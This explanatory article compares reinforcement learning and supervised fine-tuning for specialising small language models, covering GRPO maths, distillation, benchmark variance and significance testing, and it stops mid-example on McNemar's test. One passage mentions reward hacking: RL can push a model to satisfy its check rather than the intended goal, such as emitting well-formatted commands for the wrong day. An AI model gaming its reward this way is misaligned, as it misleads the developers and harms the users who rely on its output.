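# Reinforcement learning versus supervised fine-tuning for specialising small language models: how to tell which one produced an improvement

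## What does it mean to say that a small model was improved by fine-tuning?

A language model is a neural network that predicts which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, while a small language model has roughly 0.5 to 14 billion, few enough to train and run on one or a few graphics processors (GPUs). Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually for a narrower job. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it generates its own answers and a reward is used to make good ones more likely and bad ones less likely. Developers who fine-tune a small model tend to report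 a higher test score and credit the method they used. That credit is often hard to justify, because scores also rise for reasons unrelated to the method, and many models have been trained with both methods.

### Why specialise a small model

The boundary between small and large is a convention. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper from the chip maker Nvidia, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough for one user. In 2025 that covered most models below 10 billion parameters. Their case for such models is largely economic. Serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning takes a few GPU-hours, so a developer can add or fix a behaviour overnight. They also point out that software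 that calls a language model repeatedly usually needs the same narrow task done each time, in one fixed format, so most of a large model's breadth goes unused.

Running a model on a phone also keeps data private and removes the need for a network. The model can read a patient's medication schedule, for example, without sending it anywhere. Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile AI Factory*, built a system that fine-tunes models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters for particular phones, and tested it on ten tasks, including spam detection and dialogue summarisation. The small models beat two frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash, on five tasks and matched them on three. The frontier models had no training for the specific tasks, only a handful of worked examples in the prompt. The comparison is still reasonable for someone choosing which model to install.

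The size of an improvement depends heavily on the model's score before fine-tuning. One of the ten tasks was to sort users' requests into 151 categories. Fine-tuning raised a 360-million-parameter model's score from 0.114 to 0.767, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a 4-billion-parameter model's from 0.743 to 0.915. The smaller model gained almost four times as much but still scored well below the larger one.

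### What the training starts from

The starting model is the exact checkpoint, or saved set of parameters, from which a training run begins. A base model has had only pretraining, which is next-token prediction on a huge body of text. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with more questions, asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. An instruction-tuned model, which has had further training on questions with good answers, replies that the capital is Paris. A distilled model has learned from a stronger one, either from its written answers or from the probabilities it gives to each token.

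These labels leave out much of a model's training history. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what later training changes inside models, describes three lines of models descended from one base model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 7B. One line is for explicit reasoning, one is for conversation, and the third, "RL-Zero", was trained with RL and no SFT.

The small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family have a more complicated training history. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training for the flagship models, beginning with SFT on long worked solutions and continuing with RL on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Alibaba instead distilled the lightweight models from larger ones, which took about a tenth of the GPU-hours. So a developer who downloads the finished Qwen3-0.6B and runs RL on it starts with a model that already carries, through distillation,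 the results of Alibaba's own SFT and RL. If the developer then says "we used only RL", that accurately describes their own training but not all the training behind the model.

### Imitation and reward

A delivery company might want to turn customers' messages into function calls, which are short structured commands that its software can execute. If a customer writes, "Can you bring order 4471 on Friday instead?", the right output is `reschedule_delivery(order=4471, day="Friday")`, which consists of a function name and its arguments.

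For SFT, the company collects perhaps a few thousand such messages and pairs each with the correct call, written by its staff or a stronger model. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model gives each token of the correct call a higher probability. The model never generates a call of its own during training. It learns the format, the function names and the company's habits together from the examples, along with any mistakes in them.

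For RL, the model gets the message alone and samples several complete answers, called rollouts. A program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring rollouts more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, compared the two methods on this kind of task and sampled eight rollouts for each message. They weighted the reward 0.2 for a valid format, 0.3 for the right function name and 0.5 for the right arguments. A reward that an automatic check can compute is called a verifiable reward. In mathematics the check compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs the code against tests. Nobody has to write example answers, as long as a program can recognise good ones.

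RL can only reinforce what the model already does now and then. If all eight rollouts are equally bad, they earn the same reward, and comparing them provides no training signal. This is one reason SFT usually comes first. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of both methods, describes SFT followed by RL as the usual order and reports a shift towards pipelines that combine them. Models like RL-Zero are the exception to this order. For function calling, Lambert suggests using SFT to teach the format and the choice of function, which is often enough to establish the skill, and RL for jobs that take several calls in a row, where what counts is whether the whole job succeeds. When a developer calls a small model "RL-trained", it is safest to assume that SFT came first, either in the developer's own pipeline or in the making of the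 starting model.

### Where the score comes from

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for grading the answers. The model answers each question, a script extracts the part of the output to be graded, a grader marks it, and the score is the average of the marks. Laskar and colleagues held back 1,000 examples from each of three datasets to use as benchmark questions.

Each of these steps can be done in more than one way. The software can pick tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question may get different answers on different runs, or it can always take the most likely token. For extraction, developers working on mathematics often ask the model to put its final answer in a box so that a script can find it. The grader may compare the answer with a known one, run tests, or, for open-ended text, use another language model to judge it. Laskar and colleagues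 counted an example as correct only if the model reproduced every call in the reference answer, but they ignored differences in capital letters and accepted a number in the form of text.

How a small model is prompted and scored matters a great deal. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building small models into a mobile app, reports that a model may produce correct JSON, a standard format for structured data, but wrap it in the marks that set off computer code in a chat, or may produce valid JSON with the wrong values in it. A strict scoring script gives both outputs zero, even though a line of code could remove the stray marks, while a wrong value could send a parcel out on the wrong day. Lambert notes that an ill-chosen prompt format can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly 0.

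Developers also have to decide how many attempts to allow. Pass@1 is the share of questions that the model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose one model always handles 70 of 100 messages correctly and never handles the other 30 correctly. Its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 70%. Another model always handles 50 of them correctly and gets each of the rest right in exactly one attempt out of eight. Its pass@1 is about 56%, but its pass@8 is 100%.

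Real models behave somewhat like this. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their fully trained versions on tasks that require tools. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but in most settings the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew towards 128. The results also varied with model size. On a simulated shopping task, the 31-billion-parameter base model in Google's Gemma 4 family caught up after about three attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter one had not caught up after 128. The delivery company's customers get one attempt, so pass@1 is the number that matters to them. Pass@k is more useful for judging whether training added an ability or made an existing one more dependable.

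Every benchmark score also rests on the absence of contamination, that is, of test questions or their answers in the model's training data.

### Four claims in one sentence

Now consider the sentence "our RL-trained 3B model improved by 20 points", where 3B stands for 3 billion parameters. It contains four claims:

1. The score rose by 20 points.
2. The model became better at the task.
3. The training caused the rise.
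4. RL, rather than SFT, caused it.

They come apart in practice, and the studies above already contain the cases.

Measuring a rise in the score requires testing the model before and after fine-tuning, on the same questions and under the same conditions. The unit also has to be stated, because developers can express the same gain in several ways and choose the one that sounds best. In the experiment by Laskar and colleagues, a 0.6B model went from 66.0% to 85.6% on xLAM, one of their three function-calling tests. That is a gain of 19.6 percentage points, a relative gain of 30%, or a cut in errors of more than half.

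That model barely changed on the two other tests, going from 19.9% to 22.3% on ToolACE and from 42.0% to 40.5% on Glaive. Its training data came from xLAM, where every message requires a function call. In the ToolACE and Glaive data, more than half of the examples require no call, and the right response is to answer in words or decline. This difference probably explains some of the gap. The model became much better at requests like those in xLAM, but not clearly better at function calling in general, so whether the training helps the delivery company depends on what its customers write.

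A higher score after fine-tuning may not be due to the training, because something else may have changed between the two measurements. Li and colleagues took Qwen3-1.7B without any fine-tuning and compressed it for phones in several ways, all nominally to 4 bits per parameter. On the 151-category test, it scored 0.351 with the default compression of one phone engine, MNN, and 0.557 with a more careful method on the same engine, a 20-point improvement without training. A developer who measured the old model under MNN's default and the fine-tuned model under the careful method would credit the training with the gain from better compression as well as its own effect.

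SFT alone raised the model's score from 66.0% to 85.6%. RL alone took the same starting model to 79.2%, and SFT on half of the data followed by RL on the other half took it to 81.1%. If the developer had run only the combined pipeline, it could have reported that its "RL-trained model improved by 15 points". The number would have been correct, but readers could not have known from it that SFT alone would have done better. One model on one dataset settles little about RL in general, and Laskar and colleagues cite an earlier study, ToolRL, in which RL mostly beat SFT on function calling. But a before-and-after score for a model trained with both methods can't show how much each contributed.

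For a company that only wants to install the finished model, the split between SFT and RL may not matter as long as the model works on the company's own messages. It matters to whoever pays for the next training run, because if SFT produced the whole gain, the money spent on RL was wasted. RL needs substantially more computation per example, because the model has to write several full answers before it can learn from any of them. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) describes a lightweight mathematics model whose developers used RL alone in their own training, which took 13,109 GPU-hours and cost about $26,000. Belcak and colleagues put ordinary fine-tuning of a small model at a few GPU-hours. These jobs are too different for the ratio to be a guide to any particular case, and SFT also requires somebody to write the examples or pay for a stronger model to do it.

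A team that wants to reproduce another team's improvement needs to know whether it came from the example answers used in SFT or the reward used in RL. If it came from the example answers, the team should collect example answers. If it came from the reward, the team needs a reliable automatic check and a starting model that already succeeds some of the time. An RL recipe that worked after a round of SFT may make little progress on a model that hasn't had one, because the model produces too few good rollouts to reinforce.

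Anyone deciding how far to trust the model also needs to know where to look for faults. After SFT, that means the examples, because the model tends to inherit the errors of whoever wrote them. After RL, it means the reward, because RL, as Lambert warns, pushes a model towards whatever satisfies the check, even if that isn't what its developers wanted. At the delivery company, a reward that gave too much credit for format could produce a model that sends correctly formatted commands for the wrong day.

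## How do the two methods change a model, step by step?

Both SFT and RL repeat one small operation. Given a prompt and an answer, the training software calculates how to change each of the model's parameters to make that answer more probable, then moves them all slightly in that direction or the opposite one. The methods differ in where the answers come from and how much each answer changes the parameters.

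### One SFT update

Take the delivery company's customer who wants order 4471 on Friday. The right answer is `reschedule_delivery(order=4471, day="Friday")`. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. SFT minimises the negative logarithm of that product, the negative log-likelihood:

loss = −log p(y | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

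Here x is the message and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the example answer. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) use this loss in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, where they train a 7-billion-parameter model on physics problems with each method.

Suppose the order number and `Friday` are each a single token, and the model gives the order number a probability of 0.9 but `Friday` only 0.2, because it is more likely to write a date there. The order number adds 0.11 to the loss and `Friday` adds 1.61. The upward push on a correct token is proportional to one minus its probability, so `Friday` gets a push of 0.8 and the order number a push of 0.1. Every competing token gets a downward push proportional to its probability. The software carries these pushes back through the network and adjusts the parameters slightly, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning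 rate. Afterwards, the probability of `Friday` might be 0.25, and the software moves on to the next example.

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, never from its own. In use, it has to continue from whatever it has written. If it makes an early mistake that no example contains, further mistakes become more likely. Jiang and colleagues trace this weakness to behaviour cloning, an older form of learning by imitation that SFT closely resembles. Lambert explains that, in the classical theory, an imitator's errors can grow with the square of the task's length, while a learner corrected on its own attempts can keep the growth proportional to the length. He treats this as an analogy for language models because the theory's assumptions don't fit them well. The weakness matters little for a one-line function call and much more for a mathematical solution of several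 thousand tokens.

### One GRPO update

The aim of RL is to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over the answers the model itself would give. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

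A reward means little until there is something to compare it with. An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network to predict how much reward each prompt usually brings. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, drops that network and compares several answers to the same prompt with one another. The result of the comparison is the advantage:

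A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model samples eight calls for one message, and each call gets a reward of 1 if it is exactly right and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right call has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong call has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The software raises the probability of every token in the two right calls and lowers it for every token in the six wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages.

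If all eight calls are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model has used computation to generate eight answers, but its parameters don't change, apart from any effect of the KL penalty. The table gives the advantages for other groups of eight, and the last column gives the sum of their absolute values.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Total push |
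|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Accounts of GRPO disagree about which prompts it favours. Lambert writes that dividing by the standard deviation favours prompts on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) write in *RL in Name Only?* that very easy and very hard prompts get smaller weights. Both descriptions fit the table, where a lone right answer gets a large push but its group as a whole gets a smaller one than an evenly split group. Hard prompts count for less in Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division. The total push for a group with one right answer in eight falls from 66% to 44% of the push for an evenly split group.

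The full GRPO objective for a group of G answers adds a safeguard:

objective = (1/G) Σ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL

The ratio ρ is the answer's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability when the model sampled it. It starts at 1 and changes as the software makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts. With ε = 0.2, a right answer stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more probable, and a wrong answer once it has become 20% less probable. Most implementations apply this clipping to each token separately. Settings vary a lot between projects. Woodward and colleagues, for example, sampled 32 rollouts per problem, set the clipping limits at a 28% rise and a 20% fall in probability, and used no KL penalty.

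Standard GRPO also divides each answer's push by the answer's length, so long wrong answers are penalised less per token than short ones. With an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a push of −0.0058 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only a quarter of that in one of 400 tokens. When Samineni and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, its wrong answers grew longer during training while its right answers stayed about the same length. Longer outputs after RL therefore don't necessarily mean that the model has learned to reason more.

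### Where the two methods meet

The formulas look different, but for a 0/1 reward the RL update turns out to consist of SFT updates. The expected reward for one prompt is a sum over all possible answers:

J = Σ p(y | x) · r(y)

Only p depends on the parameters, so the gradient, the direction in which J rises fastest, is

∇J = Σ r(y) · ∇p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x) · r(y) · ∇log p(y | x)

The second step uses a rule from calculus, ∇log p = ∇p / p. A sum weighted by p(y | x) is an average over answers that the model samples, so the software can estimate it from rollouts. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the wrong answers drop out:

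∇J = P × (average of ∇log p(y | x) over the model's own right answers)

P is the model's chance of answering this prompt correctly, and ∇log p(y | x) is the direction of an SFT update with y as the training example. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the two gradients in this way.

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and runs SFT on the rest. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out that this is a simple form of RL, which differs from the formula above only in lacking the factor P. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show that the plain policy gradient maximises P itself, while rejection sampling maximises approximately the logarithm of P and GRPO approximately the arcsine of the square root of P. The methods therefore differ in how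 much weight they give hard prompts. Compared with a prompt that the model gets right half the time, one that it gets right 5% of the time has the same weight under the plain gradient, 2.3 times the weight under GRPO and 10 times the weight under rejection sampling. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these scalings.

GRPO's subtraction of the mean reward preserves the equivalence. On average, it changes the update only by a constant factor, and it makes the estimate less noisy. It also directly lowers the probability of wrong answers, which under the plain gradient lose probability only because right answers gain it.

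The equivalence depends on fresh samples. Developers who use rejection sampling often generate one large batch and train on it for many steps, so the later steps use answers from an outdated version of the model. In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines tested an extreme case by running SFT on Qwen3-32B with the model's own unfiltered answers, which should have taught it nothing. The model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate, probably because each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution by chance and these small errors build up.

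Samineni and colleagues tested how much the other parts of GRPO contribute. They trained the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. They compared GRPO with versions of repeated SFT, in which the current model sampled five answers per question, an automatic verifier marked them, and training then raised the probability of the right ones, lowered that of the wrong ones, or did both with a fixed weight. On GSM8K, all the methods scored about 65% with the smaller model and 85% with the larger. On Countdown, SFT on right answers alone did slightly better than GRPO with the smaller model and worse with the larger, but the confidence intervals overlapped when the results were averaged over two runs. Two runs are few, and the results appear noisy,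 since GRPO without its KL penalty trailed in the main Countdown comparison but led slightly with the smaller model in the two-run average.

The "SFT" in this experiment samples from the current model and relies on a verifier, so by the definitions used here it can be read as RL with simpler weights, even though the title suggests that RL is a misnomer. Repeatedly training the model on its own marked answers came close to GRPO. The experiment did not test SFT on answers that somebody else wrote.

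### SFT seen as RL

Jiang and colleagues translate in the other direction, writing SFT as a policy gradient. The example answer earns a reward of 1/p, where p is the probability the model already gives it, and every other answer earns zero. An example with a probability of 0.5 therefore has an implied reward of 2, and one with a probability of 0.001 has an implied reward of 1,000. SFT thus pushes the model most strongly towards the answers it was least likely to give, which is useful for teaching something new but can make training erratic.

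*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives a more careful account, based on reward-weighted regression. Suppose the examples are the correct answers from some source, such as a stronger model. Let u be an answer's probability under the model divided by its probability under the source. The expected reward, which RL maximises, is then the average of u over the source's answers, with incorrect answers counted as zero. Since u is never less than 1 + log u, the SFT objective is, apart from constants, a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact only when u = 1, and it becomes looser as the model moves away from the source.

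One remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each example's loss by its current probability, which cancels the 1/p. Zhu and colleagues proved that this tightens the bound, but they also found that training concentrates on examples to which the model already assigns high probability, which makes them likelier still and causes the model to drift. Their method adds a KL penalty to DFT to keep the model close to its starting point. With 10,000 medical training questions, Llama-2-7B averaged 31.4% before training, 33.4% after SFT, 29.2% after DFT, and 42.0% after DFT with the penalty. Adding the penalty to ordinary SFT gave only 31.0%, so the gain needed both changes. In mathematics, where DFT was already strong, the penalty helped less, and with 30,000 examples DFT alone stayed slightly ahead. The performance of an "SFT baseline" can therefore differ considerably depending on how the developer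 weights the examples and limits drift.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation takes its answers from the model in training, like RL, and its grading from a stronger teacher, token by token. The student writes an answer. The teacher doesn't write anything. It reads the student's answer and computes the probability that it would have given each token. The advantage of a token is then

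A = log p(token | teacher) − log p(token | student)

The student might write `Thursday` when the correct word is `Friday`. If it gave `Thursday` a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the advantage is −4.1. If the student gave the correct function name a probability of 0.90 and the teacher gives it 0.95, the advantage for that token is +0.05. GRPO would have given every token in this call the same negative advantage. Averaged over the student's answers, the method minimises the KL divergence from student to teacher. Computing the divergence only for the tokens the student wrote gives an unbiased estimate, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this version as the most common. The developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and usually a teacher that splits text into the same tokens as the student.

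In an example from Thinking Machines, a 4-billion-parameter student model treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misguided lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

### Five ingredients

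In practice the methods differ in five ways, and a typical comparison of "SFT" with "RL" changes all five at once.

| | SFT on given answers | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the answers | People or a stronger model | The model itself | The model itself | The model itself |
| Answers per prompt | Usually one | Every right one, or a selection | Often 5 to 32 | A few, for example 4 |
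| Do wrong answers push back? | No | No | Yes | Yes, at the faulty tokens |
| Signal | A target for each token | A pass or fail for each answer | One number for each answer | A score for each token |
| Limit on drift | None built in | None built in | Clipping, often a KL penalty | A pull towards a fixed teacher |

The first row needs a qualification, because a model that learns from its own answers can still be influenced by a stronger model. Woodward and colleagues used a frontier model to write the problems for their RL run, and they note that this is also an indirect form of distillation, since the student practises on problems the teacher could write and check.

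RL can train a model on far more answers than SFT does, even when both use the same questions. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the answers for one set of mathematics problems in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. An SFT set with one correct answer per question held about 15,600 answers, while an RL run with eight rollouts per question trained on about 138,000, of which about 39,000 were correct.

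The evidence is mixed on how much the wrong answers contribute. Jiang and colleagues cite work in which only penalising wrong answers often matched ordinary RL. In experiments by Samineni and colleagues, this approach did about as well as ordinary RL on GSM8K but far worse on Countdown. A plausible reason is that lowering the probability of one wrong answer spreads that probability over all the other answers, which helps only if the right answer is already among the likely ones.

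Thinking Machines points out that a reward carries the same amount of information however long the answer is, whereas token-by-token grading carries more for longer answers. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up with the teacher in fewer than 10 steps. Most of the RL training had gone into finding a good strategy, and copying that strategy took much less. But grading more tokens isn't always better. In *DIAL-OPD* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher reached 38.4% when it trained on a random 80% of the graded tokens and only 30.2% when it trained on all of them. The paper suggests that such a small student may be unable to use everything a larger teacher provides.

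Drift is easiest to see when SFT teaches new facts. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents. Its score on questions about those documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 45%. When ordinary chat made up 30% of the training data, the scores were 36% and 79%. On-policy distillation of that model, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, then raised them to 41% and 83%. SFT supplied the knowledge and distillation restored instruction-following, so the final model needed both.

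### Why the size of the model matters

The share of groups that RL wastes depends on how often the model already succeeds. If a model solves a problem 25% of the time, all eight answers are wrong in only 10% of groups. At a success rate of 5% the share is 66%, and at 1% it is 92%. Small models succeed less often on hard tasks, so they waste more of their rollouts, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing.

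*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested that limit with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The task was to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each, which the model never managed. Ordinary RL failed, and so did three methods designed to provide finer-grained rewards or more varied answers. All four worked on a network with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%. When training also included an equal number of problems with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large networks through RL as well. The choice of easier problems mattered, since after practice on networks with only two branches, the model often explored two branches and stopped.

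Larger models have the same problem when the task is harder. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained with RL on real software bugs. Only about 5% of its rollouts passed any test. The run was stable, but the average reward went from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at step 146.

SFT has no such threshold, because it raises the probability of the example even if the model would never have written it. SFT can therefore teach a small model a kind of solution that the model lacks.

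Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* that RL should be applied to a larger model, whose discoveries the small one can then copy. GRPO applied directly to Qwen3-1.7B reached 75.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. They also ran GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter teacher, then trained the small model in two stages, first with SFT-like training on the teacher's answers and then with on-policy distillation. The small model then scored 79.3%. The score fell to 77.6% without the first stage and to 76.0% without the second. With a teacher that had not been trained with RL, it was 71.5%, lower than with direct GRPO, so the teacher's size can't explain the gain. The comparison holds the number of problems fixed but not the computation, and running RL on an 8-billion-parameter model takes more.

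RL also improved the small model after this preparation. In a version that held back half the problems, the two stages brought the model to 75.4%, and GRPO on the held-back half then raised it to 78.5%. Further training on the problems it had already seen added only 0.3 points.

SFT before RL has to make correct answers possible, but it can also do harm if it makes the model's answers too similar. *POPE* (2026) reports that SFT on correct solutions concentrated a model's probability on a narrow range of continuations. During the RL that followed, the model explored less and solved fewer hard problems than a model that skipped the SFT and was given the opening of a reference solution as a guide during RL.

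## Is the improvement real, or is it chance or a weak baseline?

With either method, the difference in score between the starting model and the trained model can overstate the effect of training. The trained model may have scored well by chance, or the developer may have tested the starting model under conditions that hid part of its ability. Several published gains from RL shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the tests.

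### Published gains, tested again

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested small mathematics models that anyone can download. Other teams had made many of these by using RL to further train the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had distilled from its large reasoning model R1. The most important test was AIME 2024, the 30 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

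The researchers first measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same. They ran nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the tokens sampled. Pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 points between runs. The spreads were widest on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and AMC 2023, which has 40. One more correct answer on AIME 2024 adds 3.3 points. The paper calls the 5-to-15-point figures standard deviations, but the standard deviations in its main AIME 2024 results are all below 9 points, so the larger figures are probably the differences between the best and worst runs.

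They then tested all the models with the same software and hardware, sampling settings tuned for each model, and ten runs on each of the smallest tests. On AIME 2024, the distilled starting model scored 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on tests of this kind, but their three models scored between 28.9% and 31.3%. DeepScaleR, also trained with RL from the starting model, scored 37.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

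On the newer problems of AIME 2025, DeepScaleR kept its lead over its starting model, scoring 30.3% against 22.3%. FastCuRL's lead fell from 7.6 points to 4.7, which the paper interprets as overfitting to the older test, although 30 problems are too few to distinguish those two gains. The clearest case of a gain that didn't carry over was LIMR, trained with RL from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained 10 points on AIME 2024 but lost 0.9 on AIME 2025. It also gained 12 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, so the training had some effect beyond one test. Open Reasoner Zero, trained from the general base model Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 3.3% to 19.7% on AIME 2024 and from 0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025.

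These results cover models from early 2025. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested several of them and added newer ones. They used one answer checker and one family of prompts, and averaged the results of 32 separate attempts at each question. The table shows AIME scores in per cent. The "reported" column gives the developers' own figures, as Tu and colleagues list them.

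| Model (1.5B) | AIME 2024, reported | AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues | AIME 2024, Tu and colleagues | AIME 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues | AIME 2025, Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled starting model | – | 28.7 | 31.2 | 22.3 | 24.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 30.3 | 30.5 |
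| Nemotron, version 1 | 48.1 | – | 45.6 | – | 33.9 |
| Nemotron, version 2 | – | – | 51.8 | – | 32.9 |

The two teams' results agree closely. Open-RS3 has no measurable lead over the starting model on AIME 2024, while DeepScaleR leads it by 6 to 8 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Nvidia made its Nemotron models by training the same starting model with RL for much longer. The second version gained about 21 points on AIME 2024 and 9 on AIME 2025, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 49.5% to 61.7%. RL can therefore improve a distilled small model substantially, and the weak results of early 2025 probably reflect the training recipes of that time. Some of the improvement still fades on the newer test, though, since version 2 beat version 1 by 6 points on AIME 2024 but scored a point lower on AIME 2025.

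### How much of a score is luck

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A model that scores 30% on 30 questions has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 14% to 46%. On 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 1.4 points. Small tests can also rank models in the wrong order. *What Broke & Why* mentions a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the author expanded the evaluation to 500.

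It is tempting to deal with this by running the small test many times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why that helps only in part. The uncertainty has two sources:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + sampling variance / K) / n

The first term exists because some questions are harder for the model than others, so its score depends on which ones the test happens to contain. The second exists because the model can answer the same question differently on each run, and this term shrinks as the number of runs K grows.

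The distilled starting model's score of 28.7% on 30 problems gives a single run a standard error of 8.26 points. Random sampling of the model's answers contributes 4.8 points, the standard deviation between runs. Because variances add, the selection of problems contributes √(8.26² − 4.8²) = 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the sampling part to 1.5 points but the total only to 6.9, and even a thousand runs would leave the total at about 6.7. The "±4.8" beside the score therefore describes how much another run on the same 30 problems might differ, and understates the uncertainty about how the model would do on AIME problems in general.

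Developers sometimes lower the temperature, a setting that makes sampling less random, to get steadier scores. Miller advises against this because the model behaves differently at the new temperature. Lowering it may also only convert variation between repeated answers to the same question into variation between questions, which averaging repeated answers can't reduce. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that accuracy tended to peak at higher temperatures.

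The formula assumes that the questions are independent. MGSM, a mathematics test, contains the same 250 problems in several languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. When Miller allowed for this with real models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The delivery company would have the same difficulty if it generated 1,000 test messages from 50 templates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

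### Comparing two models on the same questions

When both models are tested on the same questions, much of the chance variation from the choice of questions cancels out, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. The developer gets this benefit only by comparing the models question by question instead of comparing their two averages.

Suppose a company tests its model on 300 questions before and after training. The trained model solves 60 questions that the starting model failed, and fails 40 that the starting model solved. The gain is (60 − 40) / 300 = 6.7 points. McNemar's test ignores the 200 questions on which the result stayed the same. If training had no effect, each of the other 100 would be equally likely to change in either direction, so the test compares the difference with what coin tosses would produce:

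z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2.0

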